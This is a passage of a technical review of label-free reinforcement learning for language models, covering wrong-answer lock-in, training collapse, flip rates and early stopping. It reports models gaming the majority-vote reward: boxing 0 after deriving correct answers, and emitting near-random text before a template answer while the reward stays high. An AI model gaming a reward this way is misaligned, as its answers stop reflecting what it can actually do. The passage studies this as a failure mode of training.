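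Pass@1 can rise during lock-in. For example, suppose the correct answer leads on one problem with 50% of the samples, but has only 30% on another, where a wrong answer leads. Average accuracy is 40%. If the leading answer takes over completely on both problems, accuracy becomes 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The average rises to 50%, but the model can no longer find the correct answer to the second problem.

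### Six possible outcomes

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems in the most detail, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They ran TTRL on AMC, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, using three models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each problem got 64 votes, and the objective had no penalty for drifting from a reference model. For each problem they recorded the label accuracy, defined as the fraction of samples that match the gold label. They compared its average over the first three checkpoints with its average over the last five and sorted the problems into six classes. The last two columns give the shares on MATH-500.

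| Class | Initial label accuracy | Final label accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Always Right | At least 0.7 | At least 0.6 | 2.8% | 63.0% |
| Degraded | At least 0.5 | More than 0.2 below the initial value | 53.8% | 13.8% |
| Learned | Below 0.15 | At least 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Marginal Degraded | From 0.15 to below 0.7 | More than 0.15 below the initial value | 6.4% | 2.0% |
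| Marginal Stable | From 0.15 to below 0.7 | At most 0.15 below the initial value, or higher | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Always Wrong | Below 0.15 | Below 0.5 | 36.4% | 20.2% |

Each Marginal Stable share is 100% minus the other five shares. For Qwen3-4B, 74.4% of the problems were Stable Always Right, 0.8% Degraded and 0.4% Learned.

Lin and colleagues report that, across the three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, 44.5% of problems were answered correctly throughout training, 21.6% degraded and 0.7% were learned. They conclude that training corrupted about 31 problems for every one learned, and that most of the gains reported for TTRL are sharpening.

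The ratio of 31 degraded problems to 1 learned problem comes mostly from Llama on MATH-500. Three models and 530 problems make 1,590 cases, of which 21.6%, or about 343, degraded. Llama on MATH-500 accounts for 269 of these, compared with 1 learned problem. On the same benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B had 69 degraded problems and 3 learned, and Qwen3-4B had 4 degraded and 2 learned. The AIME sets are too small to add much, since one problem is 3.3% of a set. On AIME 2024, Llama had one degraded problem and one learned problem.

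Llama showed almost no degradation on AIME 2025, where nearly every problem was Always Wrong. A simple explanation is that a problem must start with at least 50% label accuracy to count as Degraded, and Llama had practically no such problems. The share of Degraded problems therefore does not measure how often lock-in occurs, since an Always Wrong problem stays in that class when a wrong majority locks in. Lin and colleagues suggest instead that voting rarely produces a false consensus when a benchmark is entirely beyond a model, but the AIME 2025 run of Wang and colleagues contradicts this.

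### Can the classes support the conclusion?

The thresholds for gains and losses differ. A problem whose label accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0.75 counts as Degraded, although the correct answer still wins nearly every vote. A problem that rises from 0.2 to 1.0 counts as Marginal Stable, not Learned. The classes, as Lin and colleagues describe them, also overlap and leave gaps. The fall to 0.75 also counts as Stable Always Right, while a fall from 0.75 to 0.58 fits none of the six classes.

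These flaws matter less for the Llama result because the average fall among its Degraded problems on MATH-500 was 0.63, far above the threshold of 0.2, and only about two problems were Marginal Stable.

A bigger concern is that the initial value averages three checkpoints, so any improvement before the third counts partly as something the model could already do. Qwen3-4B rose from 52.9% to 89.1% on MATH-500, yet only 0.4% of the problems were classed as Learned. Much of that rise may come from half-reliable answers becoming reliable, but a large early jump would also keep problems out of the Learned class.

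The main difficulty is that the reported falls in label accuracy do not fit the reported gains in pass@1. Llama's pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% during TTRL. Lin and colleagues say this is because sharpening on problems the model already solved outweighs the degradation. But only 2.8% of Llama's problems were Stable Always Right, and label accuracy on those fell slightly, by 0.04 on average. Weighting the average change in each class by its size gives an overall fall in label accuracy of about 36 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same calculation gives a fall of about 9 points, while pass@1 rose from 77.2% to 81.0%.

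The final accuracies are also inconsistent. Even if every Llama problem ended with the highest label accuracy that its class and the average changes allow, the mean would be about 31%, well below the measured pass@1 of 52.1%. An appendix describes the tracked quantity as the accuracy of the pseudo-label, not of the samples, but this explains little of the gap because the two are nearly equal once an answer has locked in. Perhaps the training and validation runs sampled or scored responses differently. Whatever the cause, the 53.8% figure should be treated with caution.

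Wang and colleagues took the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved by majority vote before training and checked how many the adapted model still solved. It solved about 90% of them, along with some problems outside the original set. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct still solved nearly all of its own. Wang and colleagues do not state which training method they used for these runs, so the comparison with TTRL is imperfect. Still, a loss of about 10% is far below what Lin and colleagues found, where 269 Llama problems degraded and 14 stayed right. Both papers support the claim that training can destroy correct majorities, but their results differ too much to support a common estimate of how often this happens.

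### The extinction window

Lin and colleagues describe degradation as a competition between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one, which ends early when the wrong one gains a lasting majority. They call the short period in which the correct answer can still win the "correct-answer extinction window".

The main evidence is the share of votes won by the correct answer on problems that ended as Degraded or Always Wrong. For Llama on MATH-500, this share fell from about 58% to nearly zero by the final third of training. The correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the votes were unstable and in 3.3% after they had settled. The unstable period lasted roughly the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the AIME sets. Problems that became Degraded rarely returned to Stable Always Right, as expected after lock-in.

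Some of this decline comes from how the problems were selected, since problems chosen because they ended badly will tend to look better at the start. The curve also shows that the loss came early and was nearly complete.

Few of the votes may have been close, even though the starting value was 58%. Degraded problems make up about 60% of this group, and Always Wrong problems make up the rest. The correct answer would win about 60% of the votes overall if it won nearly all of them on Degraded problems and nearly none on Always Wrong problems.

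An average fall of 0.63 requires an average starting accuracy of at least 0.63. A correct answer that appears in 63% of samples wins a vote of 64 samples about 98% of the time, even if all the other samples agree on a single wrong answer, so the feedback loop should have strengthened such answers. The loop can explain why a lost problem stays lost, but not why so many apparently safe problems were lost.

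Lin and colleagues suggest that training on hard problems worsens performance on easier ones. This is possible, because the model uses the same parameters for all problems. It would also fit the single-problem runs of He and colleagues, in which only one correct greedy answer turned wrong. Lin and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would be to remove the hard problems and see whether the model still solves the easier ones.

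Their supporting figures use the term "match rate" for two different quantities. In the introduction, it means pseudo-label accuracy, the fraction of problems whose majority answer equals the gold label. In the analysis and the method, it means vote share, the fraction of samples that agree with the majority answer. When wrong answers lock in, pseudo-label accuracy falls and vote share rises, so a reader who confuses the two will draw the opposite conclusion from a curve.

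In the plot of pseudo-label accuracy for Llama on AMC, the correct answer still won the vote on over 31% of the problems early in training. A later plot shows vote share, pooled across the three models on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500. In the early phase, the wrong answer held less than half the votes on roughly 30% of Degraded problems and at least half on the other 70%. Every Degraded problem by definition began with the correct answer in at least half the samples, so if both measurements are right, the wrong answer overtook the correct one on most of these problems within that early phase.

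### The flip rate as a warning sign

Measuring pseudo-label accuracy requires an answer key, so it cannot warn anyone during real label-free training. Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate instead. For a whole batch, it is the fraction of problems whose majority answer differs from the one in the previous vote. For a single problem, it is the fraction of recent votes that changed the answer:

$$\mathrm{FR}_t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t} \mathbf{1}[\hat a_s \neq \hat a_{s-1}]$$

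Here $\hat a_s$ is the pseudo-label from vote $s$, and the window $W$ is five votes in the experiments. If six successive votes give 42, 36, 42, 42, 36 and 36, the answer changes three times out of five and the flip rate is 0.6. Training on MATH-500 made 30 passes through the problems. If each problem gets one vote per pass, a window of five covers a sixth of the run, so the flip rate is a rather slow warning signal.

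In their runs, the flip rate typically rose early, then dropped as the votes settled, and pass@1 fell visibly only after that. The running example shows why this order is unsurprising. At the start, the correct answer, 36, beats 42 in about 17% of 64-sample votes, so two successive votes disagree about 28% of the time. After one full optimisation step, the flip rate is practically zero, even though the correct answer still appears in almost a fifth of the samples.

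A drop in the flip rate can therefore serve as a warning before the correct answer is gone. But the same drop occurs when the correct answer is taking over, and no drop occurs when a wrong answer leads decisively from the first vote. Lin and colleagues also record whether a problem was ever contested, which they believe separates harmless settling from dangerous settling. However, a contested problem can settle on the correct answer or a wrong one, and the record of flips does not show which.

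Lin and colleagues also treat the order of events as causal evidence. In runs with Qwen2.5-7B, their remedy, TTRL-Guard, lowered the peak flip rate, and its accuracy advantage appeared after the window had closed. On AMC, the final scores were 53.8% with the remedy and 52.4% without it, a difference of about one problem out of 83. They describe the final scores of the five methods in this comparison as nearly identical. The remedy also changes the rewards in several ways at once, so even a clear gain would not show that fewer flips caused it.

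The fixed-vote experiment by He and colleagues is evidence against that reading, because accuracy still fell to zero even though no pseudo-label could flip.

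## How whole training runs collapse

Collapse affects a whole training run, unlike lock-in, which affects a single question. Accuracy falls on many questions, including some the model used to answer correctly and some outside the training set, while the majority-vote reward stays high or keeps rising. In the most extreme form, called degenerate consensus, the model gives the same final answer to every question.

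Sharpening alone does not cause a run to collapse. If the model's answers to each question converged to the most common initial answer, final accuracy would equal the untrained model's majority-vote accuracy, which is usually higher than its single-sample accuracy. For a run to end below its starting accuracy, updates for some questions must also change the answers to others.

### Why one answer to everything earns full reward

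For any one question, the average majority-vote reward is the vote share of the winning answer. Over $N$ questions, the average is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_a s_i(a)$$

where $s_i(a)$ is the fraction of samples for question $i$ that give answer $a$. $R$ reaches its maximum of 1 when the samples for each question are unanimous. The correct answers do not appear in the formula, and nothing in it requires different questions to have different answers. Take four questions whose correct answers are 36, 5, 12 and 8:

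| The model's unanimous answers | Majority-vote reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 36, 5, 12, 8 | 1 | 100% |
| 42, 5, 12, 8 | 1 | 75% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0% |

Shafayat and colleagues conclude that a model can maximize this reward by ignoring the question and always giving the same answer, and that long training may well produce such a model if this is easier than learning to solve the problems. But this is only one of many optima, and they do not show which one a run will reach. Updates also stop once a model's answers are unanimous, so each of the three models in the table would stay roughly as it is. The outcome therefore depends on how training proceeds before then.

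### A run that peaks and then fails

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 competition problems. They measured its average accuracy on the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC problems. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as in a run trained on gold labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the gold-label run kept improving slowly.

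As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the model's divergence from the base model suddenly jumped. The outputs had become strings of almost random tokens, followed by a template answer that was nearly the same for every question. Only the final answer counts in the vote, so the text before it can degrade without lowering the reward.

With 16 questions per step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, or 37% to 55% of the collection. If the run used every question once before repeating any, as is usual, the decline began before any question was repeated, so repeated votes on the same question cannot explain it. On 12,000 easier problems from MATH, the decline appeared only after more than two passes.

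A training run can collapse without the model settling on the same answer to every question. In He and colleagues' fixed-vote run, accuracy fell to zero even though a constant answer could not have earned full reward.

### Different rewards, different failures

He et al. compared five intrinsic rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, tuning the settings separately for each reward. All five followed a rise-then-fall pattern, but the failures looked different.

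| Reward | Failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote and self-certainty | Gradual decline, without collapse in the first pass | The vote acts on answers, not tokens; self-certainty sharpens less aggressively |
| Sequence probability | Very short responses | Every extra token lowers the product |
| Token entropy and average log-probability | Repetitive text | Predictable tokens improve the average |

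The second and third rows follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response about 0.00003. Averaging removes this penalty on length, but a model can instead raise its average by repeating tokens. Suppose 100 tokens of real reasoning have an average log-probability of −0.5. Adding 100 repeated tokens averaging −0.01 raises the overall average to about −0.26, although the response is no better.

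The researchers also varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the number of samples per question. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. They then combined the most stable choices in one long run, which collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. It had processed some 68,000 questions by then, whereas the run by Shafayat and colleagues peaked after fewer than 10,000. The two runs used different models and batch sizes, so their step counts are not directly comparable.

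Experiments on programming problems suggest that averaging a reward over length does not prevent responses from shrinking, although He and colleagues expected that it probably would. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already fine-tuned on long reasoning examples, with four certainty-based rewards: self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability, and the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. All four average over length, yet the typical response shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. In a comparison run rewarded by real test cases, responses stayed at about 5,300 tokens.

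One plausible reason is that long reasoning contains points of uncertainty, such as where the model considers another approach. Dropping them raises average certainty even when the reward doesn't penalize length. Consistent with this, the density of words associated with reasoning fell by more than half under all four rewards. Repetition also increased, so outputs can become shorter and more repetitive at the same time.

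Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose before it fell. The model trained on token entropy reached 16.6% at step 30, slightly above the 15.4% that the model trained on real tests reached at step 100. The model trained on self-certainty had dropped to 9.3% by step 200. Some of the early gain may come from the limit of 8,192 tokens per response. Responses averaged 7,300 tokens, so many must have come close to the limit or hit it, and shorter ones would finish more often. When the researchers doubled the limit for evaluation, the model trained on real tests led at step 80 with 17.9%, compared with 14.7% for the best certainty-based method.

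Jin and colleagues then tested whether real test cases could repair the damage. They trained checkpoints from the self-certainty run for 40 more steps each, with rewards from tests. The checkpoint from step 50 reached 15.1%, about the same as a model trained on tests from the start. Those from steps 80 and 105 reached only 12.5% and 12.0%. The researchers conclude that later training cannot recover the lost performance, although 40 steps are only enough to show that it does not recover quickly. The damage occurred within the first pass through their 6,753 problems, which ended at step 105 with 64 problems per step.

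They did not test majority voting because correct programs can differ in their text, which makes agreement hard to define without running them. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) runs all the sampled programs on generated inputs and scores each program by the fraction of inputs on which its output matches the most common one. This makes voting possible for code, but if most of the programs share a bug, they still get high scores.

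### The number of training questions

He et al. found that dataset size had a large effect. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority vote on random subsets of DAPO. Every run used 32 questions per step for 600 steps, so the model made many more passes over the smaller subsets.

| Training questions | Passes in 600 steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Collapse |
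| 2,048 | 9.4 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

Across three random seeds, none of the 32-question runs collapsed and all of the 512-question runs did. The researchers suggest that a small question set leads to local overfitting, in which the model becomes more certain about a few questions but keeps its general behaviour. In support, they report that divergence from the base model after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512.

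This evidence is fairly weak. The divergence was measured on the training questions, so it does not show how far the model had moved on others. A smaller divergence could also mean that training had effectively stopped. With 32 questions, the model's answers soon became unanimous, after which the vote produced no further updates. Shafayat and colleagues suggest this second explanation for their own test-time runs, where the model soon agrees with itself on every question in a small set, while a large set keeps supplying new questions on which it can become more consistent.

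Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns the idea of a race between questions into a mathematical model. Each of $N$ questions has two possible answers, + and −, and the log-odds of + on question $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only question $i$, while $v$ affects all of them, as a general preference for a certain number might. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this shared influence. With three samples per question, a vote moves the log-odds on average in proportion to

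$$F(z_i) = p_i(1-p_i)(2p_i-1)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of +. This is positive if + leads and negative if − leads, so on its own each question sharpens towards its current favourite. Training on all the questions together, with step size $\eta$, gives

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all questions. The first term is the question's own sharpening. It shrinks as $N$ grows because each question gets a smaller share of the training. The second is the push through the shared parameter, which every question contributes to, so it does not shrink.

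If half the questions favour each answer, the shared pushes cancel. But random sampling soon tilts $v$ slightly one way. The tilt grows while the questions are undecided, with $p_i$ between about 0.21 and 0.79, and shrinks once they are more certain. With few questions, each becomes certain before the tilt matters. With many, the tilt has time to carry even the questions that favoured the other answer. The critical number is approximately

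$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random tilt, $a$ is the initial distance of the log-odds from zero, and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the largest value of $F$. Halving the shared influence roughly quadruples the number of questions that training can use safely. A model that is more certain at the start can also use more.

In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and an initial probability of 62% for each favoured answer, the transition came at about 536 questions. This is close to the threshold in the DAPO experiment, but Ding chose $\lambda$ rather than measuring it in a language model, so the match is not evidence that the simulation describes real training.

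A more informative test trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compare the sums of two groups of three digits. A version built without a shared direction never collapsed, and adding one back caused collapse, which supports the mechanism. The quantitative predictions did much worse. Forecasts based on the untrained network's properties were right about the likelier outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network outside the theory's danger zone collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Adding a reward for varied answers across questions prevented the network from giving one answer to everything but did not preserve its accuracy, which is further evidence that degenerate consensus is only one form of collapse.

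Test-time training usually involves few questions, so the size effect may explain why it tends to be more stable. He and colleagues compared training on 40 AMC problems with training on all of DAPO. The AMC run did not collapse, and accuracy improved on those problems and on AIME 2024, which the model had not trained on. In the DAPO run, accuracy rose and then fell, as before. The two sets differ in content as well as size, but the stable runs on small DAPO subsets suggest that size matters more.

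Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse in a test-time run on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They report that the model's predictions still shrank to a single response for nearly every problem. This must mean one response per problem, since accuracy could not have stayed high if all 30 problems shared one response. The model had settled on one answer to nearly every problem, whether right or wrong, without reaching degenerate consensus.

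On code, test-time training only slowed the decline. Jin and colleagues trained on 279 LiveCodeBench problems, and responses began to collapse at around step 70. Training on self-certainty lowered accuracy on the same problems from 16% to 10%, while training on token entropy held it at about 14%. The paper describes these runs as three passes over the problems, but the 136 reported steps would be about 31 passes at its default batch size, so it is unclear how often the model saw each problem.

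### Differences between models

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared how Qwen and Llama models respond to three kinds of limited supervision: very few examples, wrong labels, and rewards without labels. The tasks were mathematics, science questions and two kinds of computer-generated graph puzzles.

The label-free runs used 1,024 problems. Sixteen samples per problem determined the pseudo-label, and the first eight were used for the update. Under majority voting, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematical text, improved and kept its gains, and it did so in both mathematics and science. Among the models that failed, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose, and Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while but collapsed after about 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every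 setting. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, the collapse came after about 200 steps.

These results come from a relatively favourable set of questions. For each model, the researchers kept only problems that it solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. This filter needs gold labels and removes the questions on which a vote has almost no chance of finding the correct answer.

Two responses from Qwen2.5-3B at step 846 show that the model had learned to give 0 as its final answer even after working out the correct one. One question asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water for a given concentration. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then put 0 in the box for the final answer. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction proportional to its speed. The model derived the correct expression, $\tau_0/k$, and again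 boxed 0. Both responses earned full reward because the model had also boxed 0 in all the other samples.

These two examples show that accuracy can fall to zero before the model loses the ability to solve the problems, but they are too few to establish how often this happened. Scoring final answers cannot distinguish this model from the one whose reasoning had turned into random tokens, although this model would presumably be easier to repair.

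To explain the differences, Rahman and colleagues measured how quickly each model reached 99% of its highest training reward when it trained on eight problems with gold labels. In mathematics, this took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 302 steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B 170 and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 55. They interpret fast saturation as a sign that a model is memorising answers instead of learning methods that transfer.

Experiments with wrong labels support the same conclusion. The researchers replaced a share of the gold labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. At 50%, however, Qwen got worse on the graph puzzles, and Llama got worse in both mathematics and science. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong labels, so the model fitted wrong answers about as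 easily as right ones.

Llama's responses were less faithful than Qwen's, meaning that the written reasoning less often supported the final answer. They were also more varied, so lack of variety did not explain the failures. The faithfulness finding depends on another language model's judgment of responses to eight prompts per checkpoint. In a check of 16 responses, different judge models broadly agreed, and the researchers also made a small comparison with human judgment.

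They then tried to make Llama-3.2-3B more like the successful models before starting reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning it on 43,500 worked solutions with explicit reasoning let it improve when rewarded by majority vote, but fine-tuning it on only the final solutions to the same problems did not. It improved most when it had first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning in the solutions and dismiss the extra computation as negligible next to the 52 billion tokens of mathematical training. But the versions with explicit reasoning contain about four times as many tokens, and the researchers' argument doesn't apply to the comparison without that training. The recovery also used correct answers at an earlier stage, when the researchers kept only worked solutions that ended in the correct answer.

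It is also unclear whether the improved model would get through a long run without collapsing. The paper's standard run is 496 updates. If these runs were the same length, they ended before the point at which Qwen2.5-3B collapsed.

### Is collapse inevitable?

He and colleagues describe the rise-then-fall pattern as universal and eventual collapse as inevitable once the model's confidence no longer matches correctness. The exceptions in their own results include the small subsets, the AMC run, and a run on DAPO in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout training. Reward accuracy measures how often the vote gives the same reward as a gold label would. For the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell to near zero by step 200. Other groups also found exceptions, including the mathematics run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a run by Shafayat and colleagues that showed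 no collapse in three passes over the easiest third of DAPO.

The runs on subsets of 32 and 128 questions lasted only 600 steps, whereas the most stable run on the full collection lasted until about step 1,000. The shorter runs may therefore have ended too early to show a collapse. Permanent stability is still plausible for the 32-question runs, because the model had become unanimous. It would also be plausible for the 128-question runs if the model had become unanimous there, but the length of the runs alone cannot show whether it had.

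The runs that don't collapse mostly involve either few questions or a model that was already fairly reliable on them, but neither condition always prevents collapse. The accuracy of Wang and colleagues' small model fell to zero on just 30 AIME problems because it had almost no correct answers to reinforce. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was stable under a majority vote on mathematics, but its responses shrank within 100 steps under certainty-based rewards on code.

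The evidence therefore suggests that a model usually collapses when it trains for a long time on hundreds or thousands of questions about which it is often uncertain. It does not show that every run must collapse. The optimality argument does not show this either, because a unanimous answer earns the same reward whether it is correct or incorrect.

### Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues propose measuring how long a model trains before it collapses. Their Model Collapse Step is the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% during majority-vote training. A model that collapses later should be a better starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning with gold labels, because its confidence is a better guide to correctness.

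They tested this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, comparing each model's collapse step with its improvement on AIME 2024 after one pass through DAPO with gold labels. Models that collapsed later improved more, and the collapse step predicted improvement better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 before training. However, under settings that speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. With so few models, the correlation could come largely from the difference between the three that collapsed within 22 steps and the four that lasted longer.

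The seven collapse runs total 662 steps. With 32 questions per step, eight responses per question and 7,000 tokens per response, they use about 1.19 billion tokens. Seven full passes through 17,000 questions with gold labels use 6.66 billion, or 5.6 times as many. The reduction in tokens is greatest for weak models. The first model to collapse used 448 questions, about 38 times fewer than a full pass, while the last used 6,240, or 2.7 times fewer. A model that does not collapse has no Model Collapse Step.

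By the researchers' own definition, the measure needs gold labels, although they state that it does not. Reward accuracy compares the reward from the vote with the reward from the gold label, so calculating it requires the correct answers. The labels do not affect the training, but they are needed to tell when the run has reached the threshold. The method therefore saves computation but still requires labels for the questions used.

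A version without labels seems possible for some collapses. For example, it could record the step at which most questions in a batch receive the same answer. This would detect degenerate consensus but miss a model that gives different wrong answers to different questions. He and colleagues did not test such a substitute, so the correlation they found with later gains may not hold for it.

### Early stopping

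The simplest way to keep the early gains is to stop training before accuracy falls. The training reward can't be used to find the peak because it continues to rise even as accuracy falls. The usual solution is a validation set, a small group of questions with gold labels that the model does not train on. The training program saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, measures each copy's accuracy on the validation set, and keeps the best one.

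Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, to choose when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so the checkpoint that did best on the held-out problems was also close to the best on the others. A set of this size can clearly reveal a collapse, although small differences between neighbouring checkpoints may be noise. The gold labels affect only when training stops, not the reward, so the training itself remains label-free.

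Stopping early matters even more when training with reliable rewards will follow. In the code experiments, stopping at step 80 instead of step 50 lowered the accuracy the model could reach after 40 steps of training on real tests. But even the best overall checkpoint may have become fixed on wrong answers to individual questions.

Without labels, a sudden change in the reward or in the divergence from the base model can signal collapse, and a user who has saved earlier checkpoints can return to one from before the change. This would have worked for the DAPO run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where both quantities jumped as accuracy fell. A gradual decline, like the one with Qwen3-1.7B-Base under the majority vote, may produce no sudden change, and then only questions with known answers can show that accuracy has passed its peak.

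## Why many wrong labels do little harm

Training on majority votes often gives results close to those from gold labels, even when most of the votes are wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Dylan Wilson, Chengsong Huang and Jiaxin Huang trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, once with gold labels and once with the majority vote. The untrained model's majority answer was right on only 34% of the questions in the first batch. Yet through step 15, the two runs' accuracy on the training questions differed by about 0.2 percentage points, which is within the noise.

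Other experiments gave similar but more varied results. Wilson and colleagues compared the gains from earlier label-free methods with the gains from training on gold labels. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, plurality voting achieved 98% of the gold-label gain with Qwen2.5-3B and 69% with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Self-Rewarded Training achieved between 55% and 100%. TTRL achieved more than 100%, but the comparison favours it because it trained on the test questions and the gold-label model did not.

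Sharpening cannot explain all of this, because on its own it cannot raise a model above its initial majority-vote accuracy. Zuo and colleagues report that on MATH-500, the majority vote over 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 66.4% of the time before TTRL, while a single sample was right 83.4% of the time afterward. Some of that rise may have little to do with the votes, since even rewards unrelated to correctness can raise the scores of Qwen models. But the model must have ended up correctly answering many questions that its initial majority vote got wrong.

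### Correct rewards from a wrong label

Part of the explanation is what Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong pseudo-label still gives a sample the correct reward. A sample that disagrees with a wrong label is usually wrong too, so it should get a reward of 0, and it does. In the eight-sample example, where 42 beats the correct answer, 36, the three 42s wrongly get 1 and the two 36s wrongly get 0, but the other three answers are also wrong and correctly get 0, so three of the eight rewards are correct.

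Let $f$ be the vote share of the winning answer and $c$ the share of the correct one. When the pseudo-label is wrong, the fraction of correct rewards is $1 - f - c$, which is high if the answers are scattered. On AIME 2024, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced correct pseudo-labels for 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Together, these figures imply that about 87% of the rewards were correct on the problems with a wrong pseudo-label. The model's answers were scattered, with the most frequent one making up only 16.6% of its predictions on average.

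Zuo and colleagues correctly infer that a weaker model can get more accurate rewards, but this accuracy overstates how useful the rewards are. The model solved AIME 2024 problems in about 13% of its attempts, so giving every sample a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing.

Training depends on how samples compare within their group, and here lucky hits help less. When the pseudo-label is wrong, the correlation between the advantages from the vote and those from the gold label is

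$$-\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}}$$

This correlation is never positive. In the eight-sample example it is −0.45, so the vote's rewards on balance work against the gold label, even though three of them are correct. If the winning answer had 10% of the votes and the correct one 3%, the correlation would be only −0.06. When answers are scattered, a wrong vote does almost no harm on its own question, but it doesn't help either. This protection fades as training concentrates the votes. With 90% of the samples on 42 and the rest on 36, every reward is wrong and the correlation is −1.

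### Wrong votes that help on other questions

If a model cannot learn the right answer to a question from a wrong vote on it, the improvement has to come from other questions. He et al. looked for this transfer between questions in two small experiments.

In one experiment, they chose six MATH-500 problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each problem separately. As in their other single-problem runs, the reward was a sample's average log-probability rather than a vote. During this training, the model's greedy answers to two problems it was not training on changed from wrong to right.

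Those two test problems were the same two that the model had learned to solve when it trained on them directly, and its highest-reward samples for them were usually correct from the start. Training on almost anything might have raised the model's general confidence enough for it to solve them. The experiment shows that training on errors can correct other answers, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because it tested only two hand-picked problems.

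In the other experiment, which did use the majority vote, He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each problem in DAPO and picked 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won with more than 40% of the votes. Training used groups of eight, and one or two votes matched the gold label at a few early steps. After 100 steps none did, and the majority-vote reward was approaching its maximum. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose.

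He and colleagues attribute the absence of collapse to the small number of problems. That may explain why the training did little damage, but not why scores went up. There were almost no correct votes to outweigh the wrong ones, so the wrong votes themselves must have improved the model. They may have taught it to finish its responses with a readable answer. A run rewarded only for readable answers would be a good test.

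Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, found transfer in a less extreme setting. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 DAPO problems, half of them with wrong labels. Early in training, the model's majority answers improved about equally on both halves, and more than 60% of them became correct. The wrongly labelled half fell behind only later. The researchers attribute the transfer to the parameters that all problems share, because an update that makes the correct answer to one problem more likely tends to do the same for others.

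They also derive a limit on the share of wrong labels below which correct answers gain ground even on wrongly labelled problems:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how much training on one problem helps with others, and $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems. If the two sizes are equal, the limit is 50% for $\gamma = 1$ and 20% for $\gamma = 0.25$. The theorem assumes that the model initially gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong label. It therefore does not cover the hardest case for label-free training, in which the model gives the wrong label the higher probability.

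### The batch as the unit

Wilson and colleagues address this case by analysing the whole batch instead of one question at a time. Their criterion is whether the sum of the gradients from all the questions points in the right direction.

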